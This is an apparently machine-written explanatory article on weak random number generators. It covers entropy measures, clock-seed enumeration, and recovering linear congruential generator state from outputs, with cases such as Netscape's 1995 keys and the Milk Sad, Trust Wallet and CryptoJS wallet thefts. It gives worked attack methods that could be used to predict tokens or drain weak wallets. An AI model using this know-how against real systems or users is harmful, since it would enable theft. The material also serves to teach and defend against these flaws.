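# How weak random number generators are recognised and exploited, by people and by language models

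## How computers make random numbers, and what makes them predictable

A random number generator is a device or program that produces numbers nobody can predict. Computers need these numbers whenever they create a secret, such as a disk encryption key, the phrase behind a cryptocurrency wallet, the session token that keeps a user logged in to a website, or the one-time value inside a digital signature. The algorithms that use these secrets are mostly public and strong, so an attacker often does better to target the random numbers. *Randomness Requirements for Security* (Eastlake, Schiller and Crocker, 2005), a guide for internet engineers, warned that an attacker may find it easier to reproduce the conditions under which a secret was generated, and search the few values possible under them, than to search every value of that length. People have broken deployed systems this way since at least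 1995. Language models now look for the same faults in code, and sometimes introduce them in code they write.

### From physical noise to a key

A program is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs give the same outputs, so unpredictability has to come from outside it. *Recommendation for RBG Constructions* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how a system obtains and uses it. A noise source, such as thermal noise or the jitter of a free-running oscillator, supplies raw bits. An entropy source combines the noise source with health tests and, often, a processing step that reduces bias. Its output starts a deterministic algorithm, which produces as many bits as an application needs for its keys and tokens. A circuit that draws random bits from physical noise is called a hardware generator, or TRNG.

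*Random number generator enhancements for Linux 5.17 and 5.18* (Donenfeld, 2022) describes the Linux kernel's generator, which Donenfeld maintains. The kernel gathers the timing of hardware interrupts, the output of the processor's own random number instruction and small variations in its own scheduling. It hashes all of this into a store called the entropy pool. Once it has counted 256 bits of entropy, it draws a starting value from the pool for a generator built on the ChaCha cipher, which supplies programs with random numbers. The count is the weak point, because Donenfeld doubts that anyone can estimate entropy robustly. The kernel therefore credits most sources with either one bit per event or none, depending on a fixed judgement of whether the source deserves trust.

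The deterministic algorithm in this chain is a pseudorandom number generator, or PRNG. Its starting value is the seed, and the numbers it keeps between outputs are its internal state. The same seed always gives the same sequence. For example, a toy generator could have a number from 0 to 15 as its state. At each step it multiplies the state by 5, adds 3, keeps the remainder after division by 16, and outputs the result. From the seed 7 it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and so on, going through all sixteen values before it repeats. Each value appears equally often, but anyone who knows the rule and sees an 8 can work out that 11 comes next, because each output reveals the whole state.

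MITRE's *CWE-330*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, separates statistical PRNGs of this sort from cryptographic ones. A statistical PRNG suits simulations, where only the distribution of the numbers matters. A cryptographically secure generator, or CSPRNG, must also prevent an opponent from computing earlier or later outputs from those already seen.

NIST makes that demand exact with a game. An adversary receives a sequence that came either from the generator or from an ideal source of coin flips, and must tell which. If the generator has a security strength of *s* bits and the adversary can perform 2^*w* computations (with *w* no larger than *s*), the chance of a right answer should not exceed

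1/2 + 2^(*w*−*s*−1) + ε,

where ε is negligible. For a 128-bit generator and an adversary with 2^96 computations, the edge over a coin toss is 2^−33, or about one in 8.6 billion.

A CSPRNG is still as deterministic as the toy generator. An attacker who obtains its internal state can predict every output until fresh entropy arrives. NIST contrasts this with dice, where seeing the faces now showing doesn't help a player predict the next roll. Systems therefore reseed their generators; Linux does so about every five minutes, and more often just after start-up.

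### How many candidates an attacker must try

Entropy measures how unpredictable a value is to an attacker. A value that is equally likely to be any of 2^*n* possibilities has *n* bits of entropy, and an attacker needs about 2^(*n*−1) guesses on average to find it. When some values are more likely than others, entropy can be measured in several ways. Shannon entropy is an average over all the values, −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of value *i*. Min-entropy depends only on the most likely value and equals −log₂(max *p*ᵢ).

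Shannon entropy can be much higher than min-entropy. Eastlake and colleagues imagine a generator of 128-bit keys that outputs zero half of the time and a random key otherwise. Its Shannon entropy is about 64 bits, but its min-entropy is 1 bit, and an attacker who tries only zero breaks half of the keys. NIST uses min-entropy throughout for this reason.

Entropy is a property of the process that made a number, so inspecting the number can't reveal it. If a program derives 128-bit keys from an 8-bit seed, every key looks random, but only 256 keys can ever occur. Those 256 keys are the search space, the set of candidates an attacker must try, given what the attacker already knows. Eastlake and colleagues give a subtler case, in which a program picks 32 bytes from a random position in a huge public archive of messages. The result is 256 bits long, but an attacker with the same archive only has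 to guess the position, which has perhaps a little over two dozen bits of entropy.

The table gives the time needed to try every candidate, first for one machine that makes a billion guesses a second, then for a million such machines together. On average, an attacker finds the right one in half that time.

| Entropy | Candidates | One machine | A million machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 0.07 milliseconds | under a nanosecond |
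| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds | 4 microseconds |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes | 1 millisecond |
| 72 bits | 4.7 × 10^21 | 150,000 years | 55 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.1 × 10^22 years | 1.1 × 10^16 years |

The real rate depends on how much work each guess takes. If deriving and checking a candidate is a thousand times slower, one machine needs 72 minutes to search 32 bits instead of four seconds, which is still too little time to protect anyone. At 72 bits, whether the search is feasible depends on the attacker's budget. At 128 bits, no budget is large enough, but designers still leave a margin. NIST requires 192 bits of entropy to start most generators at 128-bit strength from an entropy source.

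### The shape of an attack

An attacker narrows down the unknown value, regenerates the remaining candidates, and compares each with a check value. A check value is any data the attacker can use to test whether a guess is right, such as a public key, a wallet address or a token.

CIRCL's *Use of Cryptographically Weak Pseudo-Random Number Generator (PRNG)*, a listing of public vulnerability records, includes one from November 2026 on Cotonti, a system for running websites. Cotonti confirmed email addresses with tokens that it made by applying the hash function MD5 to the server's clock, read in microseconds. The tokens are 128 bits long, but the server's replies also give the time to the second, which leaves only a million possible clock readings, or about 20 bits of uncertainty. An attacker can compute the candidate tokens offline and submit them to the site until it accepts one.

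When a website checks the guesses, its owner can slow them down or block them. But an attacker who has a public key or wallet address can test guesses at the secret behind it on their own hardware, at full speed and unobserved, for as long as the secret protects anything of value.

In an attack called state recovery, the attacker uses algebra instead of guessing. If a generator's outputs reveal enough about its internal state, the attacker writes them as equations and solves for the state. This leaves one or a few candidates, which the attacker checks against the generator's next output.

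Using MD5 did not make Cotonti's tokens harder to predict, and a better hash function would not have either. A deterministic function gives one output for each input, so it cannot have more possible outputs than inputs. Eastlake and colleagues show this with a single random bit. Taking the exclusive-or of that bit with 0 and then of the same bit with 1 gives two bits of output, but they are always 01 or 10. Similarly, if a program expands four inputs with 12 unpredictable bits each, 48 in total, into thousands of bits of output, an attacker still has 2^48 candidates to consider.

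Deliberately slow hashing makes each guess take longer, but only by a fixed factor. A thousandfold slowdown makes guessing about as hard as 10 more bits of entropy would. Complicated home-made processing can even destroy entropy. Eastlake and colleagues recall an algorithm from Donald Knuth's textbook that was designed to be too intricate for someone reading its code to follow. In one run, it converged almost immediately to a single repeated value.

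### Why passing statistical tests proves little

People usually examine a generator by running statistical tests on its output. The best-known set is in *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues, 2010), which NIST published as SP 800-22. It has 15 tests, and a typical run uses a million bits. The tests count ones and zeros, measure the lengths of runs and look for periodic patterns, among other things. Each test gives a P value, the probability that an ideal source would produce a result at least as unusual, which determines whether the output passes or fails.

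A generator can use a strong hash function to hash a 32-bit seed followed by a counter (1, 2, 3, ...) and join the outputs together. The resulting sequence passes general-purpose statistical tests as reliably as coin flips do, because a good hash function leaves no pattern for them to find. These tests examine only the sequence they are given, so they can't detect that the generator has only 2^32 possible sequences. Someone who knows the algorithm can expose this weakness by generating all 2^32 sequences and checking whether the sample is among them, which is the same search an attacker would run. At a billion guesses a second, it takes 4.3 seconds. A false match is very unlikely, since a truly random 128-bit string would match the start of one of those sequences with a probability of only about 2^−96.

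Saarinen (2022), in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, pointed out that standard cryptographic algorithms pass the SP 800-22 test suite even without a secret seed. He also found that none of the example generators in the SP 800-22 document are secure, although many pass. One computes each new bit as the exclusive-or of the previous bit and the bit 127 places back, so anyone who has seen 127 consecutive bits can compute all the rest. Another repeatedly cubes a 512-bit number modulo 2^512 and outputs the whole result each time. The lowest byte of the result recurs every 16 blocks, or 1,024 bytes, and the suite does not detect this even though it happens more than a hundred times in a million-bit sample.

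Output that is hard to predict can also fail statistical tests. Die rolls stored as text characters fail badly, and Saarinen notes that good physical noise sources would generally fail as well, because raw noise is seldom evenly distributed.

Bassham and colleagues wrote in the suite's documentation that statistical testing cannot substitute for cryptanalysis, the study of how to break a system. Vendors and researchers still presented test results as evidence of security, and Saarinen asked NIST to withdraw the document. NIST (2022) chose to revise it instead, in particular to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators. Confidence in a CSPRNG requires an argument that breaking it means breaking a well-studied cipher or hash function, and evidence that its seed contains enough entropy.

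### Four ways to fail, and how catalogues count them

Deployed generators fail in four main ways.

- The seed is guessable. A programmer seeds the generator from something with few possible values, such as the clock. GCVE's *Use of Insufficiently Random Values*, another vulnerability listing, includes an October 2026 record on a TP-Link home camera that made the key for its video stream with a time-seeded generator. A CSPRNG seeded in the same way would be no safer.
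- The state is recoverable. The seed may be excellent, but the outputs give the state away. Seahub, a web interface for file sharing, made link passwords with the Mersenne Twister, a common non-cryptographic generator. According to a November 2026 record in CIRCL's listing, a user could request many passwords, compute the state and predict the passwords of other users.
- Entropy is missing. The design is right, but the unpredictable input never arrives, as with the Debian keys of 2008. Copying can have the same effect: Donenfeld points out that two virtual machines started from one snapshot hold the same state and so generate the same "random" numbers.
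- The program never calls its sound generator. A good generator is present, and the secret comes from somewhere else, as in the Coldcard hardware wallet in 2026.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the US non-profit MITRE maintains, classifies these flaws a little differently. CWE-330 is the broad class, covering insufficiently random values used where security depends on unpredictable ones. Its narrower entries include CWE-331 for insufficient entropy, CWE-335 for incorrect use of seeds, and CWE-338 for using a PRNG in a security context when its algorithm is not cryptographically strong. MITRE accepts CWE-338 as a label for real vulnerabilities but discourages CWE-330 as too general. None of these entries is specific to programs that fail to call an available sound generator, but the flaw fits CWE-338 if the program used a weak PRNG instead.

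CIRCL's listing had 373 vulnerabilities under CWE-338, the newest dated 17 November 2026. GCVE had 503 under CWE-330, the newest from October 2026. CVELogic's totals were much lower in June 2026, with 179 on its *CWE-338* page and 369 on its *CWE-330* page. The difference may come partly from newer reports and partly from different counting methods, but the totals don't show how much each contributes.

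The labels are also applied loosely. Cotonti's tokens are under CWE-338, although they are hashed clock readings and involve no PRNG. One of the CWE-330 records concerns the note-taking program Joplin, where the attacker could choose an identifier and did not need to predict one. A record can carry several labels, so adding the two totals would count some vulnerabilities twice.

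## Guessing the seed from clocks, process numbers and short integers

Programmers often seed a PRNG with the clock because it is always available and gives a different reading each time. That is enough for a dice game, which only has to vary from one run to the next. When the output is used as a secret, an attacker can run the same generator from every plausible clock reading and check which one reproduces the output, an attack called seed enumeration. A CSPRNG seeded this way is no safer, because the attacker only runs the generator forwards.

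### From a clock to a count of candidates

Suppose a website uses the toy generator from the previous section (multiply by 5, add 3, keep the remainder after division by 16), seeds it from a clock that runs from 0 to 15, and uses the next three outputs as a password-reset token. An attacker requests a token for their own account, receives 6-1-8, and knows that the clock read between 5 and 8 when the site started the generator. Seed 5 gives 12-15-14, seed 6 gives 1-8-11, seed 7 gives 6-1-8 and seed 8 gives 11-10-5. Only seed 7 matches, so the attacker runs a copy of the generator from that seed for three more steps and gets 11-10-5, the next user's token.

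A real attack takes the same steps with larger numbers. The attacker first learns how the program turns a seed into a token, by reading its source code or reverse-engineering the program, and then works out which seeds were possible when it ran.

If the seed is the time in whole seconds and the attacker knows only the day, there are 24 × 60 × 60 = 86,400 candidates, or about 2^16.4. The table gives the same calculation for other seeds, assuming a modest rate of one million guesses a second.

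| Seed | What the attacker knows | Candidates | Bits | Time to try all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock in seconds | The day | 86,400 | 16.4 | 0.09 seconds |
| Clock in seconds | The year | 31.5 million | 24.9 | 32 seconds |
| Clock in milliseconds | The day | 86.4 million | 26.4 | 86 seconds |
| Clock in microseconds | The day | 86.4 billion | 36.3 | 24 hours |
| Any 32-bit integer | Nothing | 4.29 billion | 32 | 72 minutes |

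A clock that is a thousand times finer adds about 10 bits. If a server reveals the time to the second, a millisecond clock has only 1,000 possible readings left, or about 10 bits. The last row is an upper limit for many programs, because common generators accept a seed of only 32 bits. If a programmer cuts a microsecond clock reading down to 32 bits, the value returns to zero every 72 minutes, and an attacker who doesn't know the date has only 4.29 billion candidates to try.

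Several seeds can produce the same short check value. If the value has *k* bits, each wrong seed matches it with probability 2^−*k*, so *N* candidates produce about *N*/2^*k* false matches. A six-digit code can take a million values, so an attacker who tests the 86,400 seeds of one day should expect about 0.09 false matches, and one who tests all 32-bit seeds should expect about 4,300. Checking a second code from the same run of the generator removes nearly all the false matches.

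### Netscape's encryption keys

In 1995 Netscape made the leading web browser, and its SSL protocol encrypted what customers sent to online shops. Someone on the cypherpunks mailing list had wondered whether following the browser's random number code with a debugger would lead to the keys more directly than trying them all. On 29 August, Goldberg (1995) told the list in *Netscape's RNG* that he had done so. Goldberg, a doctoral student at Berkeley, worked out the full attack with a fellow student, David Wagner.

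Netscape would not release the code, so Goldberg and Wagner reconstructed it from the compiled program, as they describe in *Randomness and the Netscape Browser* (January 1996). On Unix machines, the browser took the time in seconds and microseconds, its own process number, and that of the program that had launched it (the parent). It scrambled these with fixed arithmetic and hashed the result with MD5 to get a seed. From that seed it generated a "challenge", which it sent to the server unencrypted, and then the secret key. An eavesdropper could therefore test a guessed seed by checking whether it produced the same challenge.

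An attacker with an account on the same machine could list the process numbers with an ordinary system command and get the time to the second from a network monitor. Only the microseconds were unknown, and Goldberg and Wagner tried all one million possible values in about 25 seconds on a workstation of the day.

An attacker without an account also had to guess the process numbers. Each had 15 bits, so together they could have added 30 bits of uncertainty. But Netscape multiplied the parent's number by 4,096, which shifted it by only 12 bits, and then added the other number. The two therefore overlapped, and their sum had only 27 bits. With 20 bits for the microseconds, the seed had at most 47 bits of uncertainty, even in the American version, which used 128-bit keys.

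At 40,000 guesses a second, that workstation would have needed about 110 years to try 2^47 candidates. The two students reduced the number using ordinary facts about Unix. The parent's process number was often 1, which left 2^35 candidates and a search of ten days. Mail software put its own process number into message identifiers, so an attacker could send a message to a non-existent user on the machine and read a recent process number in the bounce reply. If that narrowed the browser's process number to a hundred values, the search would take about 42 minutes on one workstation. Goldberg and Wagner thought a remote attacker could do it in minutes.

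These reductions mattered most for the export version, which US law limited to 40-bit keys. Volunteers using the spare capacity of many computers had already searched all 2^40 keys in as little as 30 hours. A 47-bit search for the seed would have taken longer.

Netscape soon released a version that put more randomness into the seed. *Re* (May, 1995), a reply on the same mailing list, quoted Jeff Weinstein of Netscape admitting that he had not thought to examine the seeding code when he took over the company's security library. A year later, another Netscape engineer told the list in *Re* (Karlton, 1996) that the seed had been the problem and that the browser now reseeded its generator each time it processed the user's actions. Goldberg and Wagner blamed secrecy, arguing that only outside experts reading the source code could catch such mistakes.

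### The same ingredients in 2026

Three decades later, several Perl web libraries still used nearly the same method as Netscape to make session identifiers. According to CPAN Security Group's *CVE-2026-56016* (2026), versions of CGI::Session before 4.49 applied MD5 to the process number, the time and the output of Perl's built-in rand() function. HTTP::Session did the same with the hash function SHA-1 and a finer clock. Openwall's *CVE-2026-3256* (2026) notes that the date line in a web server's replies may reveal the time. Records from April 2026 describe the same fault in Ado::Sessions, classed under MITRE's CWE-338, and Solstice::Session, listed in GCVE's *CWE-340*. A fifth library, Mojolicious::Sessions::Storable, added a memory address, but the CPAN Security Group still judged the sources predictable or low in entropy.

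The call to rand() contributes the most uncertainty. If rand() starts from a 32-bit seed, the process number has 15 bits and the clock counts whole seconds, an identifier issued in a known second has at most 47 bits of uncertainty. A clock that counts microseconds adds up to 20 more. An attacker can log in to get an identifier of their own and check guesses against it. At a billion hashes a second, trying all 2^47 candidates for a whole-second clock takes 39 hours. If the server keeps one process running for many requests, the first success also reveals the process number and rand()'s position in its sequence. Other users' identifiers are then easy to guess, because they depend on little more than the time and how often the process has called rand() since.

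Household devices have the same weakness. The TP-Link Tapo camera from the previous section generated its video key from a time-based seed, so an attacker could guess the key by guessing when the camera made it. If the clock counted seconds and the attacker knew the day, there were 86,400 possible keys. In 2026, security researchers at TASZK reported that a weak PRNG in Xiaomi's smart cameras let attackers reliably predict values used for authentication and key agreement.

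### Wallets with 32 bits behind them

Unlike a session identifier, which is worthless once the session ends, a wallet seed has to stay secret for as long as the wallet holds money, which may be decades. Most wallets show the seed to the user as a recovery phrase of 12 to 24 words, under the BIP39 standard. Twelve words encode 128 bits and 24 words encode 256. The standard relies on the wallet program to supply bits that nobody can guess.

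In July 2023 a user found their cryptocurrency wallet empty. They had generated its recovery phrase on an offline laptop, with software they had compiled themselves, and had typed it only into hardware wallets, small devices that keep keys away from ordinary computers. A friend with similar habits had lost bitcoin in the same minute. Milk Sad's *Technical write-up*, by the researchers who investigated the theft, traced both losses to bx, the command-line tool of the open-source Libbitcoin project.

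When a user asked bx for 256 random bits, it generated them with the Mersenne Twister, seeded with a clock reading truncated to 32 bits. The researchers ran the official program twice with the clock frozen at zero, and both times it printed the same 24 words. The flaw is named after the first two, "milk sad". On a system whose clock counts nanoseconds, the 32-bit value runs through its whole range every 4.3 seconds, so knowing when a wallet was created does not narrow the search. But the researchers estimated that an average gaming computer could try all 4.29 billion seeds in a few days at most.

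On 12 July 2023 someone took about 29.65 bitcoin, then worth more than $850,000, from what looked like many unrelated owners. Milk Sad put the total across currencies above $900,000, but warned that other flaws might explain some of the losses. SECBIT's *Trust Wallet's Fomo3D Summer* (2024) later reported one candidate, a separate low-entropy flaw from 2018 in Trust Wallet, the app that most of the victims in SECBIT's investigation said they had used.

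Libbitcoin's developers disputed that bx had a bug, saying the documentation made it clear that nobody should use the command for real wallets. The documentation warned that pseudorandom seeding "can introduce cryptographic weakness into your keys". But Milk Sad found the command without any warning in several of the project's own examples and in the textbook *Mastering Bitcoin*, where Libbitcoin team members had written that it used the operating system's generator. The program also rejected requests for fewer than 128 bits as too short to be safe, so a user could reasonably conclude that it was designed with security in mind.

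The case also weakens the argument for Goldberg and Wagner's remedy, public code review. The developers switched to the Mersenne Twister in October 2016 in code that anyone could review, but the fault remained until thieves had exploited it.

Trust Wallet's browser extension, released in November 2022, had a closely related flaw. It also used the Mersenne Twister, but seeded it from the platform's random source instead of the clock. The source was sound, but the extension took only 32 bits from it. Ledger's *Funds of Every Wallet Created With The Trust Wallet Browser Extension* explained that the extension could therefore produce only 2^32 different phrases. With so few phrases, there is an even chance that two users share a wallet once about 77,000 people have created one.

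BIP39 is designed to make guessing slow. Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, counted 4,108 SHA-512 hash computations for each candidate, plus some elliptic-curve arithmetic. That adds about 12 bits of work, so a 32-bit search takes about 2^44 hash computations. A single processor would have needed months, but Ledger estimated that a few graphics cards could finish within a day.

Ledger's researchers did the computation once and stored the results in a sorted 48-gigabyte table. Binance, which owned Trust Wallet, sent them three test addresses, and they recovered all three phrases in 0.2 seconds. At one point, wallets holding about $30 million were exposed. Trust Wallet corrected the code within a week of the extension's release and warned its users privately, but waited until April 2023 to disclose the flaw publicly. In the meantime, thieves stole about $170,000 in two attacks, which the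 company promised to reimburse.

### Ill Bloom and the CryptoJS library

In July 2026 the security firm Coinspect disclosed a flaw it called Ill Bloom, after "illness blossom", the start of the first phrase that the weak generator produces. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Coinspect had rebuilt the attack and compared the resulting addresses with public records on five blockchains. Coinspect did not name the software at fault until August, when it identified a function in CryptoJS, a widely used JavaScript cryptography library.

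According to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-71851*, the developers introduced the fault in June 2014, when they changed the function after a complaint that its output was not random enough. They gave it a multiply-with-carry generator, a simple statistical PRNG, seeded from Math.random(), JavaScript's general-purpose generator. Unciphered's *Randstorm* describes how weaknesses in browsers' versions of Math.random() had already undermined wallets made with another library, BitcoinJS, which stopped using the affected code in March 2014.

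A program that asked CryptoJS for 128 bits got one of only about 2^39 possible values, and one that asked for 256 bits got one of about 2^47, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-71851 Detail*, the official US record. A 24-word phrase, which uses 256 bits, was therefore 256 times harder to guess than a 12-word phrase, which uses 128, when it should have been 2^128 times harder. Ledger's article refers to someone who checked a trillion phrases in 30 hours to win a bitcoin. At that speed, checking the 2^39 values would take about 16 hours, and the 2^47 values about six months. Trust Wallet's 2^32 phrases would take eight minutes.

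CryptoJS versions 3.2.0 and 3.2.1 used a cryptographically secure source, but the library then stopped working in some existing programs, so the developers restored the old generator, and its flaw, in 3.3.0. Antipov (2026), in *От 2^128 до жалких 2^39*, dates the lasting repair, version 4.0.0, to February 2020. The flaw puts a program at risk only if it uses the function's output as a secret.

Coinspect confirmed that five wallet apps had built recovery phrases on it. RRWallet and Milo have shut down and will not be fixed. Bexo Wallet and NanChat released corrected versions, and Bitcoin Libre had fixed the problem in 2024. Other apps may be affected. The Hacker News noted in a second report, from August 2026, that Coinspect could not examine apps that had disappeared from the stores or old versions that were no longer available.

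On 27 May 2026 thieves emptied 431 wallets of about $3.14 million. Between 30 May and 13 July they took another $2.55 million, most of it in a single transfer of $2.18 million in the digital dollar USDT. Antipov's total of at least $5.69 million is more than six times the estimate for Milk Sad. The number of potential victims is less clear, because Antipov counts 2,114 compromised phrases while The Hacker News gives the same figure for addresses, and one phrase can control many addresses.

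### One search for every victim

Netscape's attackers had to start again for each connection, because each had its own time and process numbers. Wallets lack this protection, because blockchains publish every address that has ever received money, and an attacker can check one candidate seed against millions of addresses almost as quickly as against one. Ledger looked up 32 million addresses in its table in a few minutes.

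If *N* seeds are possible and *M* victims used them, an attacker can find all *M* by trying each of the *N* candidates once, an average of *N*/*M* guesses per victim. Assuming that all of Antipov's 2,114 phrases had 12 words, Ill Bloom's 2^39 candidates come to about 2^28 guesses per phrase. This makes small wallets worth robbing. The thief of 27 May reportedly skipped only accounts that held less than about $5.

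Updating the app or typing the old phrase into a hardware wallet does not protect victims, because the same phrase always produces the same keys. They have to create a new phrase and move their money. Until they do, any later deposit is also exposed. Ledger found its table fast enough to check every new Ethereum transaction as it happened.

Researchers who run the same search can do little more than warn people. The $2.18 million belonged to someone whose phrase the thief already had in May, and who still held USDT on a second blockchain. Coinspect noticed the money on 10 June and tried to reach the owner through exchanges that the address had used, but the warning came too late. Coinspect could have computed the keys and moved the funds itself, but it declined because holding a key no longer proves ownership once others can derive it. Milk Sad's researchers had refused for similar reasons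 in 2023, since they could not have told the real owner from a thief who asked for the money back.

A completed search can also miss wallets. In 2023 Milk Sad's researchers assumed that each seed produced one phrase, as in bx, and found about 2,600 weak wallets, nearly all from a single 2018 batch. *Update #13* (2025) revisited that batch and found that its unknown creator had drawn many keys in a row from each seed. Reading further along the generator's output raised the count to 227,294 wallets, but by then they were empty. Most of the money had left between December 2023 and January 2025, and the researchers suspect that thieves had worked out the pattern first.

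## Recovering the state of a linear congruential generator

Seed enumeration works only when few seeds are possible. State recovery works even against a perfectly random seed, because the attacker calculates the generator's internal state from its outputs. The simplest target is the linear congruential generator (LCG), which computes each state from the one before:

*x*(*n*+1) = (*a*·*x*(*n*) + *c*) mod *m*

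Here *a* is the multiplier, *c* the increment and *m* the modulus, and "mod *m*" means the remainder after division by *m*. The toy generator of the previous sections is an LCG with *a* = 5, *c* = 3 and *m* = 16. *Practical seed-recovery for the PCG Pseudo-Random Number Generator* (Bouillaguet, Martinez and Sauvage, 2020) traces the method to D. H. Lehmer, who proposed an LCG in 1949 for the ENIAC, an early electronic computer. His generator multiplied by 23 and kept the remainder after division by 100,000,001.

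### Public constants

Many programs still get their random numbers from an LCG in their language's standard library. The Unix standard POSIX (The Open Group, 2024) specifies one for the drand48 family of C functions, with *m* = 2^48, *a* = 25,214,903,917 and *c* = 11. Java's general-purpose class, java.util.Random, uses the same constants. C's older function rand has no fixed algorithm, so each library supplies its own, and many use an LCG.

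An attacker rarely has to guess the constants of a standard generator. According to the Android Developers reference page for Java's *Random* class, every Java implementation must use the same algorithm, so that a given seed produces the same numbers on every machine.

As with the toy generator, an attacker who knows the constants can sometimes recover the state from one output. The function drand48 returns its whole 48-bit state as a fraction between 0 and 1, so if a program prints one such fraction in full, the attacker can compute every number that follows.

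The attacker can usually run the generator backwards too. In the toy generator, multiplying by 13 undoes multiplying by 5, because 5 × 13 = 65, which leaves 1 after division by 16. To find the value before 8, the attacker subtracts 3 to get 5, then multiplies by 13 to get 65, which again leaves 1. This works whenever *m* is a power of two and *a* is odd, as in Java and drand48. The attacker can then recover a token that a website issued last week as easily as predict the next one, provided that the generator has been running since.

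The drand48 family also has a seeding problem. Its usual seeding function, srand48, puts a 32-bit seed in the top 32 bits of the state and always sets the lowest 16 bits to 0x330E. With srand48, the generator can start from only 2^32 of its 2^48 states. A program that never seeds the generator gets the same sequence on every run. The Open Group advises programmers to avoid these functions for any non-trivial requirement unless they seed them from getentropy, the operating system's random source. A seed from getentropy is harder to guess, but it doesn't prevent state recovery, and srand48 would use only 32 bits of it.

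### Unknown constants

Keeping an LCG's constants secret does little to protect it. Suppose an attacker sees the outputs 42, 12, 7, 23 and 93 and suspects they come from an LCG, but knows none of its constants.

The attacker first subtracts each output from the next, which gives the differences −30, −5, 16 and 70. Subtraction cancels *c*, because the formula adds the same *c* every time. If *t*(*n*) is the *n*th difference, what remains is

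*t*(*n*+1) ≡ *a*·*t*(*n*) (mod *m*),

where ≡ means that the two sides differ by a multiple of *m*. Two steps multiply a difference by *a*², so *t*(*n*)·*t*(*n*+2) and *t*(*n*+1)² are both equivalent to *a*²·*t*(*n*)². Subtracting one from the other must therefore give a multiple of *m*, and the attacker can do this without knowing *a* or *m*:

- (−30) × 16 − (−5)² = −505
- (−5) × 70 − 16² = −606

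Since *m* divides both numbers, it divides their greatest common divisor, 101. *m* must also be larger than 93, the largest output, so it can only be 101.

The other constants follow from the first few outputs. The first two differences give −30*a* ≡ −5, which simplifies to 6*a* ≡ 1. Since 6 × 17 = 102 leaves 1 after division by 101, *a* = 17. Then 17 × 42 = 714 leaves 7, and the output after 42 was 12, so *c* = 12 − 7 = 5. The attacker can now predict that the next output will be 71, the remainder when 17 × 93 + 5 = 1,586 is divided by 101.

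The method worked at once because −505 and −606 are −5 and −6 times 101, and 5 and 6 have no common factor. An attacker who started two outputs later would see 7, 23, 93, 71 and 0, and would compute −5,252 and −5,454. These are −52 and −54 times 101, so their greatest common divisor is 202, twice the true modulus. If the multipliers behaved like random integers, two of them would have no common factor about 61% of the time, and five would have no factor common to all of them about 96% of the time. *Improving Classical Authentication with Quantum Communication* (2008), which writes the computed values as determinants, reports that five are enough in practice. Computing five values requires eight outputs.

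Extra outputs don't always remove the surplus factor. If *m* is a power of two, *a* is odd and *c* is even, the outputs are either all even or all odd. Every difference is then even, and every quantity computed this way is a multiple of 2*m*.

A wrong modulus usually produces a wrong prediction, which the attacker can use to correct the modulus. In the example, the constants *m* = 202, *a* = 17 and *c* = 106 reproduce 23, 93 and 71 but then predict 101, when the actual output was 0. Such an error is always a multiple of the true modulus, 101, because the wrong constants agree with the right ones modulo 101. A single error is enough to correct the modulus here, because the greatest common divisor of 202 and 101 is 101.

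Joan Boyar, then publishing as Plumstead, built a complete method on this idea in 1982. Boyar (1989), *Inferring Sequences Produced by a Linear Congruential Generator Missing Low-Order Bits*, shows that each wrong prediction at least halves the candidate modulus. After the first three outputs, the method makes at most 2 + log₂ *m* wrong predictions, which is 50 for a modulus of 2^48.

### When only the top bits are visible

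Most LCGs do not output their whole state, partly because the low bits are less random. When *m* is a power of two, the lowest *k* bits of each state depend only on the lowest *k* bits of the previous state, so they repeat after at most 2^*k* steps. The toy generator's outputs (6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5), for example, alternate between even and odd. Dropping the low bits improves the output's statistical quality and also hides part of the state from an attacker.

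In java.util.Random, a call to nextInt returns the top 32 bits of the generator's 48-bit state, which leaves 16 bits hidden. The attacker tries all 65,536 possible values of those bits, computes the next output for each and compares it with the second number from the program. Java's multiplier moves the candidates so far apart that no two of them can give the same second output. Two consecutive outputs therefore determine the state exactly, and a computer finds it in a fraction of a second. James Roper's *Cracking Random Number Generators* (2010) explained this attack to web developers, many of whom, he had found, thought it was difficult.

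Other Java functions reveal as much in a single call. nextLong joins two 32-bit outputs into one 64-bit number, so one value is enough to recover the state. A fraction from nextDouble contains the top 26 bits of one state and the top 27 bits of the next. The first 26 bits leave 2^22 candidates for the first state, or about 4.2 million. Each wrong candidate matches the other 27 bits with a probability of about 2^−27, so on average only about 0.03 wrong candidates match. The Android Developers page directs programmers to the SecureRandom class instead for anything sensitive.

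Programs often reveal only a few bits of a generator's state at a time. Minecraft builds its worlds with java.util.Random, and players have written tools that work out a world's seed from features visible in the game. *The Cost of a Real Grover Oracle* (Reeves, Sopkin and Searles, 2026), which studies how a quantum computer might do part of this search, describes how version 1.13.1 places shipwrecks. Each of a wreck's two coordinates within its region reveals the top three bits of a 48-bit state, so a wreck provides at most six bits, and a player needs at least eight wrecks to determine 48 bits. In the workflow the paper examines, the player first recovers 16 bits by other means and then tests the remaining 2^32 candidates against the wrecks.

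### Replacing the search with geometry

Trying every value of the hidden bits is practical only when few bits are hidden. The fast generator lehmer64 has a 128-bit state and outputs only the top 64 bits. Trying all 2^64 values of the rest would take 585 years at a billion guesses a second, but Bouillaguet and colleagues recover the whole state from three outputs with 31 arithmetic operations.

A smaller example shows how this is possible. This one uses the modulus 101 and the multiplier 17 again, with *c* set to zero, and the attacker sees only the tens digit of each state. Suppose the first state is in the forties and the second is below ten. Of the ten candidates from 40 to 49, only 42 and 48 fit, since they lead to 7 and 8. The attacker can't yet tell them apart, because adding 6 to a state adds only 1 to the next. The third output distinguishes them, as 7 leads to 18 and 8 leads to 35.

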